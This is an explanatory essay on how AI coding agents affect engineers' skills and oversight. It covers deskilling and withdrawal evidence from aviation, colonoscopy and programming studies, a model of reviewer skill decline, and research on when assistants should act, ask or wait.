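One engineer wrote payments code for ten years, then spent two years approving an AI agent's changes, and no longer remembers how retries and keys fit together. This is deskilling, in which a person loses a skill because a machine now does the work that exercised it. *Investigating Writing Professionals' Relationships with Generative AI* (2026) warns that professionals may not know how far their skills have decayed.

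Another engineer joined last year and has used the agent since their first day, so they never learned these skills. *Agents That Teach* (2026) describes how developers used to learn them without setting out to, by searching for answers, reading explanations, weighing alternatives and writing a fix they could justify.

The remaining engineer knows retries well but lost access to the agent in the middle of a task. They are slow because they expected an answer in seconds and have not opened the tools they need to work by hand. The next day they are as good as ever. Unlike complacency, this withdrawal effect appears after the agent is gone, when the person knows they are working alone.

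The shop can't tell these cases apart from one bad night. It would need to test experienced engineers and beginners without AI, assign half of each group at random to work with AI for several months, then take the AI away and test everyone twice. The results should differ as follows:

| Explanation | Before AI | Just after AI is removed | A few days later | People who never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
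| Skill lost | Good | Poor | Still poor | Stay good |
| Skill never formed | Poor | Poor | Still poor | Become good |
| Withdrawal effect | Good | Poor | Good | Stay good |

The last two tests have to be close together, because weeks of unaided work would retrain people who really had lost the skill.

Comparing people's scores with and without AI cannot replace an experiment. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that students did much better on assignments where AI was available than in supervised exams without it. But the exams also differed from the assignments in format, stakes and timing, so the gap does not show how AI affected the students' skills.

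*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) came closer to isolating the effect of withdrawing AI help. In one experiment, 585 people worked on 11 fraction problems, and about half of them could ask an AI assistant for the answers. The assistant then disappeared without warning, and everyone tried three more problems alone. Those who had used the version with the assistant solved 71% of these, and the others solved 77%.

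Deskilling cannot explain the difference, because people don't forget fractions in fifteen minutes. Losing the assistant may not fully explain it either, because the people without AI had just practised on 11 problems. In a smaller experiment, AI users skipped 20% of the final problems and the others skipped 11%, which suggests that losing the assistant made people quicker to give up. But that experiment may have kept weaker participants in the AI group, and the difference in skipping was not significant in the larger experiment.

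### What pilots keep and what they lose

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested airline pilots who normally leave much of the flying to automation. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, 16 pilots flew a Boeing 747-400 simulator under three conditions, ranging from full automation to flying by hand from raw instrument readings. The researchers recorded how often the pilots strayed significantly from the right speed, altitude or course.

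Werfelman (2015) reports in *Use It or Lose It* that the pilots still scanned their instruments and controlled the aircraft well, even those who said they seldom practised. They had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display. With everything switched off, pilots have to build and keep updating a picture of where they are and where they should be going, which Casner described to Inside Science as "flat-out intellectual work".

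*Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) cites a 1998 research review that similarly found that unused cognitive skills faded faster than physical ones. That is discouraging for code review, which is almost entirely cognitive.

Casner and colleagues had no record of how the same pilots flew before they spent years with automation, so a pilot who cannot keep track of position without a map may have lost the skill or never had much of it. The researchers suggest that pilots may keep their cognitive skills if they stay actively engaged while the automation flies. A pilot who works out where the aircraft should be before looking at the map is still practising the skill.

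Gan and Gan also describe a 2016 study by Haslbeck and Hoermann in which 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew a precision approach by hand. Recent flight practice predicted their performance better than total flying experience or time since flight school did. This result may be consistent with Casner and colleagues' finding that manual control lasts well, because they counted only significant deviations and could have missed a modest loss of precision. Haslbeck and Hoermann's study was also observational, and pilots who often fly by hand may do so because they are good at it.

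Some regulators already require recent practice. In the United States, airline pilots may serve on a type of aircraft only if they have made three take-offs and three landings in it in the past 90 days. Licensed reactor operators must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every quarter. Those who fall short must complete 40 hours of supervised shift work before they return. All licensed operators also take an operating test every year and practise specified abnormal events, on a simulator where necessary.

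The rule for pilots is easy to check, but it does not require them to navigate without a map, the kind of task that Casner's pilots struggled with. The reactor rules cover more because they combine regular shifts with the kind of simulator practice that Bainbridge recommended.

Encouraging people to practice a skill is less reliable when no one measures how often they do. In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration urged airlines to let pilots fly by hand more often. Three years later, government auditors found that the agency had no good way to determine how often pilots did so.

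### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

During a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspected growths on the video. Hospitals judge doctors partly by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop cancer later.

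Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and switched it on or off depending on the date. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without it in the three months after. Doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of 795 examinations in the first period and 22.4% of 648 in the second. At the earlier rate, they would have found adenomas in about 39 more patients in the second period. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

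Despite the paper's title, a withdrawal effect is a better explanation than lost practice. Doctors who are used to marks on the screen may search less thoroughly on days without them. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which doctors' eyes moved less when they used AI. Lost practice is unlikely because the 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience and still did nearly half of the examinations in the second period without AI.

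The patients and the workload changed too. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the centres used the freed capacity for people on their waiting lists. The number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those done with AI. The doctors may have been more rushed, but Zhou (2025) notes in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* that the study did not report how long they spent inspecting the bowel.

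Another result makes lost skill a less convincing explanation. When the doctors used AI in the second period, their detection rate was 25.3%, below the 28.4% they had achieved without it a few months earlier. If the software helped at all, something else, such as the different patients, had probably lowered detection. But the gap between the two rates could be due to chance.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline at a Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its examination rooms. Over three years, they compared 2,356 patients examined with AI to 2,356 similar patients examined without it. They tracked each group of doctors with a running total of how far results departed from an expected rate, which can reveal gradual change. Doctors who started with detection rates of at least 25% improved even without AI,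 and the others showed no significant change.

This study lasted much longer than the Polish one, but its doctors also kept practising without AI. They may have improved for other reasons over the three years, which could hide a small loss of skill. The two groups of patients were also less similar than the matching suggests. Doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it. In a *Reply to Henry and East*, Okumura attributes this to unmeasured differences between the patients, since AI mostly helps with small growths and these cancers were large. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* welcomes the results but notes that the study included no beginners and that some of the researchers had helped develop the AI.

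*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) studied 13 doctors in Norway who performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm, rather than counting adenomas.

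| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's results differed significantly before and after AI. This is the best evidence of the three against lasting deskilling, but it doesn't rule out a moderate loss. For the experienced doctors, the 95% confidence interval is compatible with a result anywhere between about 23% (a fall) and about 31% (a rise). Also, three of the less experienced doctors performed only 14 to 25 examinations each in the last phase.

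Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish and Norwegian results may both be right. The Polish doctors were switching between AI days and ordinary days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI and had time to readjust. If so, the harm is a withdrawal effect that fades. The Norwegian researchers could look for it by comparing each doctor's first ten examinations after AI was removed with later ones, because an average over the whole phase would hide a short drop in performance.

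| | Poland | Japan | Norway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Examinations without AI, before and after its introduction | Trends in rooms with and without AI | Same doctors before, during and after AI |
| Detection without AI | Fell | Did not decline | No significant change |
| Best at revealing | Early changes while doctors alternate | Gradual drift while doctors alternate | Losses that last after AI is removed |
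| Main weakness | Patients and workload changed | Doctors may have improved for other reasons | Few doctors, and none who never used AI |

None of these studies followed doctors who used AI in every examination for years, where deskilling seems most likely. They also cannot show whether trainees learn less with AI. The less experienced Norwegian doctors were still learning, and there was no similar group who never had AI, so nobody knows how much they would have improved without it. Sánchez's wider review of AI in diagnosis, *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), concludes that the evidence does not establish how large or lasting the harm from relying on AI is.

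### Learning a programming library with AI

The clearest evidence that AI can stop a skill from forming comes from software development. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 people who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once, so they had no Trio skills to lose.

Participants had up to 35 minutes to complete two programming tasks. Half of them, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant able to write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI that tested whether they could read code, find errors in it and explain the library's main ideas. An engineer needs all of these skills to review an agent's work. The quiz did not ask people to write code, since AI makes remembering exact commands less important.

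The AI group scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = .010) and did not finish significantly faster. Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports averages of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other group. That is a gap of 17 percentage points, but 4.15 out of 27 is about 15%.

The gap was largest on questions about finding errors. During the tasks, the median participant without AI ran into three errors, compared with one for the median participant with AI. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by resolving these errors, particularly those that required understanding how Trio works. The agent at the online shop may likewise spare a new engineer the failed attempts that would have taught them about retries.

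How people used the assistant seemed to matter a great deal. Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted the AI users into six groups:

| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 minutes | 39% |
| Asked a little at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 minutes | 35% |
| Repeatedly had it fix or check code | 4 | 31 minutes | 24% |
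| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 minutes | 68% |
| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 minutes | 86% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 minutes | 65% |

People who asked only about concepts did about as well on the quiz as those without AI. Those who handed over all the coding saved only a few minutes and missed much of what they could have learned. But the participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who already understood this kind of programming may have needed only a few questions about concepts. The highest average also comes from just two people. To find out whether asking for explanations protects learning, researchers would have to assign people to do it.

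The quiz also came right after the AI group lost its assistant, so a withdrawal effect may account for part of the gap. A second quiz a week later would help separate that effect from a difference in learning. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to reduce learning more than a chat assistant does, because agents require less human participation, but the study did not test agents.

### Why better checking can leave weaker reviewers

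Gan and Gan ask how much human skill an organisation will choose to maintain if it knows that skill fades. Suppose the shop buys an automated checker that looks for errors in the coding agent's changes, and its engineers review the changes as well. The model works like this:

1. Evidence about whether a change contains an error comes from basic tests, human skill and the checker. The model adds the three together.
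2. The more evidence there is already, the fewer additional errors an extra unit of skill will catch.
3. Skill fades unless the organisation pays for practice or training.
4. The organisation chooses the amount of practice and training that minimises their cost plus the expected harm from missed errors.
5. A better checker reduces the benefit of skill while the checker is working, so the organisation maintains less of it.
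6. When the checker fails, the organisation has to rely on whatever skill is left.

Gan and Gan measure evidence with d′, the same measure of sensitivity that vigilance researchers use:

d′² = basic evidence + human skill + checker

If reviewers wrongly flag 5% of correct changes, the share of errors they catch is Φ(d′ − 1.645), where Φ converts standard deviations on a normal curve into a proportion.

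In their illustration, Gan and Gan set basic evidence at 0.25, a weak checker at 2.25 and a strong one at 16. If an organisation added one unit to a human skill level of 0.48, detection would rise from about 53% to 64% with the weak checker, but only from 99.3% to 99.5% with the strong one.

The extra unit would be much more useful without a checker, raising detection from about 21% to 37%. But in the illustration a working checker has only a 3% chance of failing in the next period, so this benefit has little effect on what the organisation decides to pay for.

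The table shows where each organisation ends up after its checker has worked for a long time. "Practice" is the share of routine work that people still do themselves to keep up their skills.

| Checker | Practice | Human skill | Detection with checker | Detection when it first fails | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.8% |
| Medium | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 74.6% |
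| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker knowingly accepts worse performance during failures in return for better results overall. It bears the full harm of every missed error and foresees that its reviewers will lose skill. Over a long simulated history that includes failures, it misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the organisation with the weak checker. During failures, it misses 41.3%, compared with 23.0%.

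Retraining after the checker fails may come too late. If a team loses 10% of its skill every month and new training takes four months to have any effect, the team must start retraining while it still has at least 1/0.9⁴, or about 1.52, times the skill it needs.

### Testing the assumptions

All these figures come from invented parameters, so the model shows that a better checker can weaken human review, but not how often this happens. That result depends most on the assumption that skill and the checker can replace each other. An engineer who understands payments may make better use of a warning about a key than one who does not. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, some programmers produced evidence of a defect but failed to see what it meant. If skill helps people use a checker's evidence, a better checker could make skill more valuable. Gan and Gan acknowledge this and suggest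 testing whether the checker adds more for highly skilled reviewers than for others.

How quickly skill fades is also uncertain. The illustration assumes a loss of 15% per period without defining the length of a period, and the aviation and colonoscopy studies don't provide a rate. Casner's results suggest that some skills last for years with little practice. But an organisation can lose skill even if nobody forgets anything, because when experienced engineers leave the shop, their replacements may have learned the job with an agent and never acquired the same knowledge. Gan and Gan's model can include this in the rate of loss.

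Two other assumptions probably make the results too optimistic. In the model, people notice at once that the checker has failed and begin to rebuild their skills. If a checker stopped catching one type of error without anyone noticing, the shop would have no reason to start rebuilding them. People in the model also make full use of the checker's evidence without deferring to it, which leaves out automation bias.

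However, an organisation may not need its reviewers to take over. The shop could stop releasing changes until the checker works again, with little disruption if the failure lasts a day. If it has to continue, reviewers could hold back more changes that look doubtful. In the illustration, if reviewers accept false alarms on 20% of sound changes instead of 5%, detection at the start of a failure rises from 21.5% to 50.6%.

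Keeping a reserve of skill may also be affordable. Requiring people to keep enough skill to detect at least half of errors without the checker adds about 15% to costs for the organisation with the strong checker. It adds nothing for the other two, which already keep that much skill.

The shop could measure its engineers' skill by planting known errors among changes it has already verified and asking the engineers to find them without the checker. Small tests would not be precise enough to track gradual losses. Even with 100 faulty and 100 sound changes, the standard error of d′ is about 0.25, so the shop would have to combine results from several engineers or wait longer between tests.

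Gan and Gan propose a larger study in which teams receive a checker in random order and researchers repeatedly test them without it, while recording how much they practise. Randomly assigning extra training to some teams would show whether it prevents a decline. Retesting people after a few days of working unaided would also help distinguish lost skill from a withdrawal effect.

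## Mixed-initiative interaction: when a system should act, ask or wait

The double charges at the online shop began with a choice the coding agent made alone. Before writing the code, it could have asked the engineer whether the bank's reply could ever get lost after the bank took the money. Answering would have taken a minute and made the engineer think about lost replies. But an agent that asked about every detail would save the engineer hardly any work. Research on mixed initiative is largely about when a system should act on its own, ask, or leave the person alone.

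### From a geography tutor to shared planning

In 1970, conventional teaching programs worked through texts, questions and expected answers that a teacher had typed in. Carbonell (1970) proposed storing facts as a network of linked concepts instead. A program could then use the network both to generate its own questions and to answer the student's, which made a "mixed-initiative dialogue" possible. Carbonell's program, SCHOLAR, taught the geography of South America.

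*Comparison of Two Teaching Strategies in Computer-Assisted Instruction* (Collins, 1974) reproduces a session in which SCHOLAR asks for the capital of Chile. Instead of answering, the student asks for some cities in Chile. SCHOLAR lists eight and invites the student to answer or ask something else. The student, who has gained a hint by briefly taking the initiative, picks Santiago.

Collins also ran three experiments, each with eight high-school students, comparing SCHOLAR's tutoring with a version that presented a block of facts and then tested students on them. Students learned significantly more from the tutoring in two of the three. But Collins attributed most of the difference to the tutor going over the material again in more depth, and found that letting students ask questions added only a little. Eight students are too few to measure a small benefit well, but the result gives no reason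 to assume that sharing the initiative improves the outcome by itself.

Dialogue researchers went on to study how people pass the lead back and forth. In *Mixed Initiative in Dialogue*, Walker and Whittaker (1990) applied a set of rules for these shifts to 1,862 turns of conversation. They found that people passed the lead very differently when carrying out a task together than when one was advising the other.

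Chu-Carroll and Brown, in *Tracking Initiative in Collaborative Dialogue Interactions*, argued for separating dialogue initiative, which is leading the conversation, from task initiative, which is proposing what to do. In their example, a student who plans to take a course asks an adviser for the name of its teacher. If the adviser just names the teacher, the student keeps both kinds of initiative. If the adviser points out that the student lacks a prerequisite, the adviser takes the dialogue initiative, but the student still has to work out a new plan. If the adviser also recommends a different course, the adviser takes the task initiative too.

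Researchers labelled 1,042 turns of dialogue in which a manager planned rail shipments with a partner who played the part of a computer system. The partner led the conversation in 30% of the turns but proposed what to do in only 4%. These figures are approximate, because people who labelled the same sample often disagreed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored .69 on who led the conversation (dialogue initiative) and .57 on who proposed what to do (task initiative).

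### Why approving every step is not enough

Someone can lead both the conversation and the planning without authority to carry out the plan, so it helps to separate control, the power to start or stop an action, from both kinds of initiative.

| | What it settles | Example at the online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Dialogue initiative | What to talk about | The agent asks whether the bank ever loses its replies |
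| Task initiative | What to do | The engineer proposes using one key for every attempt at a payment |
| Control | Whether it happens | Only the engineer can put the change live |

Suppose the shop makes the agent request approval for every edit and command. The engineer then controls which steps are carried out, but the agent proposes every step and decides what to bring up. *Mixed-Initiative Dialogue Systems for Collaborative Problem-Solving* (Ferguson and Allen, 2005) describes true mixed-initiative dialogue as dialogue in which goals can come from either the user or the system. An engineer who can only accept or reject steps cannot add a goal, such as handling lost replies, and have the agent change its plan.

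The agent also asks at the wrong points. It asks permission to run a harmless test, but chooses the payment key in the middle of an edit without asking. As a safeguard, approval can still stop a dangerous command if approval fatigue has not set in, but it is not a way of sharing the work.

Hearst, in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*, defines the approach as a flexible strategy in which each party, human or computer, contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. The idea that each party should do what it does best resembles the Fitts list, but the emphasis on timing is new. Timing became the subject of the best-known work on mixed initiative.

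### LookOut and the twelve principles

In the 1990s, some interface designers wanted software agents that would do things for people, while others wanted better tools for people to do things themselves. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), argued for combining the two. The paper's example is LookOut, an assistant for Microsoft's email and calendar program, Outlook. It worked like this:

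1. When the user opened an email, a text classifier estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or schedule an appointment. Its first training set had about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling.
2. Depending on that probability, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or went ahead.
3. If it went ahead, it worked out the date and time from the text, opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment.
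4. The user corrected the draft and saved it, or closed it.
5. LookOut recorded which emails had led to scheduling and used them in later training.

LookOut also timed its offers of help. Horvitz recorded how long people spent on a message before opening the calendar and found that they took longer over longer messages, up to a point. Based on this pattern, LookOut delayed its offer to avoid interrupting someone who was still reading.

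According to Mutlu, in *AI as Design Material*, LookOut never became a product. Mutlu's lecture sorts Horvitz's twelve principles into four questions for a designer:

| Question | Horvitz's principles | How LookOut applied them |
|---|---|---|
| Is it worth acting? | Offer real value over doing it by hand; weigh costs and benefits | Saved the user from finding the day and typing in the details |
| Does the system know enough? | Allow for uncertainty about the user's goals; ask about important doubts; do less when less certain | Showed the whole week if it could not identify the day |
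| Is the timing right? | Consider the user's attention; limit the cost of poor guesses; behave politely | Withdrew a question if the user did not respond |
| Can the user stay in control? | Let the user start and stop the service; let the user refine results; remember recent exchanges; keep learning | Had an icon for starting it by hand, and left the draft open to editing |

Several of the principles assume that the system will often guess wrong. Showing the right week is useful even if the user has to find the day, and a busy person can easily ignore a question that disappears by itself.

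### Deriving the thresholds

Horvitz chose between acting and waiting by expected utility, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is. Suppose the engineer is editing the payments code, and the agent notices that no test covers lost replies. It could write one immediately in the file the engineer has open. Let *p* be the probability that the engineer wants this. The expected utilities are:

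acting: *p* × u(act, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(act, unwanted)

waiting: *p* × u(wait, wanted) + (1 − *p*) × u(wait, unwanted)

Setting the two equal and solving for *p* gives the threshold above which the agent should act:

*p*\* = harm / (harm + benefit)

Here, harm is how much worse acting is than waiting when the engineer does not want the test, and benefit is how much better acting is when the engineer does. If harm and benefit are equal, the agent should act whenever the engineer is more likely than not to want the test. If the harm is nine times the benefit, the agent needs to be 90% sure that the engineer wants it.

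Asking adds a third line to the calculation. A question usually costs less than an unwanted action, but it is worth less than simply doing what the person wanted. With invented utilities, the three options compare as follows:

| | Wanted | Unwanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8*p* |
| Ask | 0.8 | 0.75 | 0.75 + 0.05*p* |
| Wait | 0.4 | 1 | 1 − 0.6*p* |

If the agent couldn't ask, it would act when *p* was above 0.8/(0.8 + 0.6), or about 0.57. If it can ask, waiting and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.6*p* = 0.75 + 0.05*p*, which gives *p* of about 0.38. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.75 + 0.05*p* = 0.2 + 0.8*p*, which gives about 0.73. The agent should wait below 0.38, ask between 0.38 and 0.73, and act above 0.73.

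The thresholds move with the situation, because the utilities do. Each row below changes the starting figures only as described:

| Situation | What changes | Asks from | Acts from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | Nothing | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| The engineer is deep in other work | Unwanted action falls to 0 | 0.38 | 0.79 |
| The engineer is deep in other work, and questions disrupt it too | Unwanted action falls to 0 and an unwanted question to 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
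| The agent writes the test in a separate draft | Unwanted action rises to 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.56 |
| Customers are being charged twice, so delay is costly | Waiting when help is wanted falls to 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.73 |

When questions become more disruptive, the agent asks in a narrower range of cases, and in some cases where it would have asked, it now acts instead of staying silent. If the value of asking were just 0.13 lower in the starting case, whether or not the engineer wanted the test, asking would never be the best choice. The separate draft shows how a designer can make it reasonable for an agent to act more often without improving its guesses.

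The rule depends on how accurately the agent estimates *p*. If the agent estimates 0.9 when the true value is 0.6, it acts and gets an expected utility of 0.68, although asking would have given 0.78. The estimate also has to address the right uncertainty. The engineer certainly wanted the service to retry failed payments, but the important uncertainty was what the bank does with a new key. An agent that never considered that question had no reason to ask.

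### What the rule leaves out

When SCHOLAR asks a student for the capital of Chile, the student would often like to be told the answer. An assistant that counted only the immediate usefulness of its help would give the answer whenever it was confident the student wanted it, and the student would learn little from the lesson. Horvitz's rule, at least as LookOut applied it, has this weakness because it values each action separately, by its immediate result, and leaves out what the person will know or be able to do later.

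A designer can add the missing value to the utilities. Suppose writing the test by hand is worth an extra 0.15, because it keeps the engineer in practice, and answering the agent's question an extra 0.05, because the engineer at least thinks about lost replies. Both additions apply only if the engineer wants the test, since otherwise nobody writes it. When the test is wanted, the utility of waiting rises from 0.4 to 0.55 and that of asking from 0.8 to 0.85. The agent should then wait if the probability that the engineer wants the test is below about 0.45, instead of 0.38, and act only if it is above about 0.79, instead of 0.73.

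Larger values change the rule more. If answering the question were worth more than an extra 0.2, the agent should never act without asking, even if it were certain what the engineer wanted. If doing the work by hand were worth more than an extra 0.6, an agent that was certain what the engineer wanted would do better to wait than to act. A good tutor is in roughly this position when they know the student wants the answer but hold it back.

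The calculation is simple, but nobody knows what values to use. An engineer loses almost no skill when the agent writes one test, but may have forgotten how to write tests by the time it has written two hundred. The agent could therefore be right to act each time, considering each act on its own, and still leave the engineer worse off. The value of keeping the skill also depends on how often the engineer will have to work without the agent, which the shop can only guess.

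The agent also will not learn this value by tracking which suggestions people accept. An engineer who understands the payments service less each month may accept more suggestions, and the agent would treat that as a reason to act more often.

Researchers can test people's understanding directly, but this takes time. In *Vibe-GUIDE* (2026), participants worked with a coding agent for 45 minutes and then took a comprehension test lasting about 20 minutes. *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026) set out to examine both how well 14 developers understood an agent's code and how well they thought they understood it. Such tests can measure what someone understands at the end of a session, but not whether that person could trace a failure six months later. Scheduling regular hands-on work, as Bainbridge advised, may be more practical for the shop than having the agent estimate the value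 of that work each time.

### What proactive assistants gain and what they interrupt

In *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy*, Bui and Evangelopoulos (2026) apply Horvitz's rule to coding agents, which they say should choose between notifying the developer, asking a question, drafting a change and staying silent. They found no public documentation that any of the five deployed systems they compared considered how disruptive an interruption would be or treated silence as an option. Some of these systems start work on a schedule or when an event occurs, but that does not involve judging whether the developer should hear about it now. The assistants in recent experiments also used fairly simple timing rules.

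In *Need Help?* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024), 65 students programmed for 20 minutes with an ordinary chat assistant and 20 minutes with one of three proactive assistants, which also made unprompted suggestions. Their code passed about 12 to 18% more of the test cases with the proactive assistants. But only the proactive assistants could see the students' code, so some of the gain may have come from better information. One participant gave this as the reason for preferring the proactive version.

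The comparison between the proactive assistants is more informative about timing. Two waited at least 20 seconds between suggestions, and 90% and 80% of the students who used them preferred them to ordinary chat. The third waited only 5 seconds and offered more suggestions at once. Only 47% preferred it, and some called it distracting or annoying. It raised test results by about as much as one of the slower versions, so measuring only finished work would have missed that students liked it less.

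Pu, Lazaro and colleagues (2025), in *Assistance or Disruption?*, had 18 people complete three programming tasks, each with a different version of an assistant. The first version responded only when asked. The second also stepped in unasked, for example when the person ran the program. The third added a cursor that showed where the assistant was working, and could hold conversations attached to particular lines of code. Participants rated disruption and their awareness of the AI's actions from 1 to 7.

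| Version | Time to take in each response | Disruption | Awareness of the AI's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responds only when asked | 34.5 seconds | 1.56 | 6.56 |
| Proactive | 19.8 seconds | 4.61 | 4.17 |
| Proactive, with visible cursor and local conversations | 18.7 seconds | 3.78 | 5.44 |

People took in each response about 15 seconds faster when the assistant was proactive, but they didn't finish the tasks significantly sooner. They also found it harder to follow what the AI was doing. The visible cursor seemed to help, and eight participants said it did, but the two proactive versions didn't differ significantly in how disruptive they were. Some participants reported that they understood the code less well, and half shifted at least partly to observing and reviewing.

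The assistant intervened 398 times. Participants made use of 53% of the interventions, ignored or didn't notice 35%, and found 12% disruptive. Offers worked best at natural breaks, such as after someone had run the program. Participants said they were often thinking hard when they stopped typing, though the designers had expected them to have attention to spare. A system that uses idle time to estimate how disruptive an interruption would be can therefore mistake a bad time to interrupt for a good one.

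Bui and Evangelopoulos cite research in which developers needed 10 to 15 minutes to recover from an interruption while fixing bugs, and 30 to 60 minutes during architecture or security work. If each response saves 15 seconds, about 40 are needed to make up for one 10-minute recovery. Recovering from the disruptions that Pu and colleagues recorded must have taken much less than 10 minutes, because there was roughly one per task and the tasks averaged only about 17 minutes. But someone tracing a payment failure through several services has far more to lose from an interruption than someone writing a short program in a laboratory.

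In *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) followed 15 professional developers through five days of their own work. The study supports the finding about natural breaks, although it was not a controlled experiment. Developers accepted 52% of the offers to review code they had just committed (saved as a finished piece of work). When the assistant offered further help after they had rejected one of its edits, they accepted 31% of the offers and dismissed 62%. However, the offers differed in content as well as timing, and people may not want more help from an assistant whose last suggestion they disliked.

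The developers also responded to suggestions faster when the assistant had started the conversation (45 seconds on average) than when they had started it themselves (101 seconds). Kuo and colleagues interpret this as greater efficiency. It could also mean that people ask for help with harder problems, or that they look less closely at suggestions they did not request. Only 27% of the developers rated the suggestions as reliable, so it is not clear that responding quickly is good.

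### Agents that ask before they build

Clarifying questions can greatly improve an agent's work when a request leaves something out. In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), agents that could get the missing details from a user did up to 74% better on incomplete programming requests than agents that had to proceed without them. But the models struggled to tell incomplete requests from complete ones, so they often couldn't judge when to ask.

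This was still a problem in October 2026. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents left to decide whether to ask often miss necessary questions. An alternative is to have the model write several programs from the same request and ask about the points where they behave differently. If one version of the payments code reuses the key and another creates a new one, the agent asks which the user wants. Earlier methods of this kind produced many needless questions. *CONTRA* adds a step that filters them out, and with all four models tested it scored best on a measure that penalises both missed and needless questions.

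Sometimes the agent can find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) models an agent that is missing one requirement and can either search for it or ask a busy person. The agent should ask only after a certain number of searches have failed, and that number rises with the penalty for submitting a question. In one illustration, it asks at once when the penalty is 1.5 or less, after three failed searches when it is 8, and after six when it is 60. The payments agent might therefore check the bank's documentation before asking the engineer. It should be more careful about drawing conclusions from the shop's own code. The instructions for the agents in *SWE-Clar* (2026), a test in which they question a simulated client, describe what existing code does as evidence of what the client wants, not proof.

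An agent also needs to estimate how much an answer matters. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had agents weigh the expected benefit of each question against the effort it would require from the user, much as Horvitz proposed. In four domains, including medical diagnosis and flight booking, this method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned thresholds.

In *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026), agents with a limited budget of interruptions earned more reward than agents that asked whenever a question promised enough information. The difference was 3.0 and 4.2 points in two comparisons where the burden on the user was equal. The agents without a budget counted only how far an answer would reduce uncertainty, so they could value a question about the colour of a button as highly as one about the payment key. The result is therefore a reason to count consequences, not evidence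 against Horvitz's method. A budget also accounts for the fact that a tenth question in an hour probably burdens the engineer more than the first, which valuing each question separately misses.

According to *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), several theories predict that the value of a question also depends on when the agent asks it. For example, if the agent asks about lost replies after building the whole retry system around new keys, it has to redo much of its work.

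None of these methods guarantees that the agent will ask the right question. If every program it drafts creates a new key for each attempt, comparing them reveals no disagreement, and the agent confidently goes ahead. The engineer, who may remember the last time the bank lost a reply, then has to raise the issue, ideally before the agent starts writing.

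## Changing the division of work while it is under way

A rule for when to act, ask or wait applies to one step at a time. The online shop can also move a whole part of the job between the engineer and the coding agent while work goes on. On a quiet morning, the engineer might write the payments code and leave only the tests to the agent. During a sale, with alarms going off, the agent might do everything except give final approval.

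In adaptive automation the system changes the division of work during the task, and in adaptable automation the person does. In *Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation*, Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues (2024) contrast both with static automation, in which designers fix the division beforehand. They count an ordinary autopilot as static even though pilots can switch it off, so the line between static and adaptable depends partly on how many settings a person can choose from.

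### What sets off a change

An adaptive system needs a rule for when to shift the work. Parasuraman, Cosenzo and De Visser (2009) list four kinds of trigger in *Adaptive Automation for Human Supervision of Multiple Uninhabited Vehicles*, and designers can combine them.

| Trigger | Example at the online shop | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Critical event | Two charges for one order arrive close together, and the agent loses its permission to release changes | Designers have to foresee the event |
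| The person's performance | The engineer misses several planted errors, and an automatic checker joins the review | Performance has to drop first |
| The person's physiology | An eye tracker suggests overload, and the agent takes on the routine repairs | The same signals change for other reasons |
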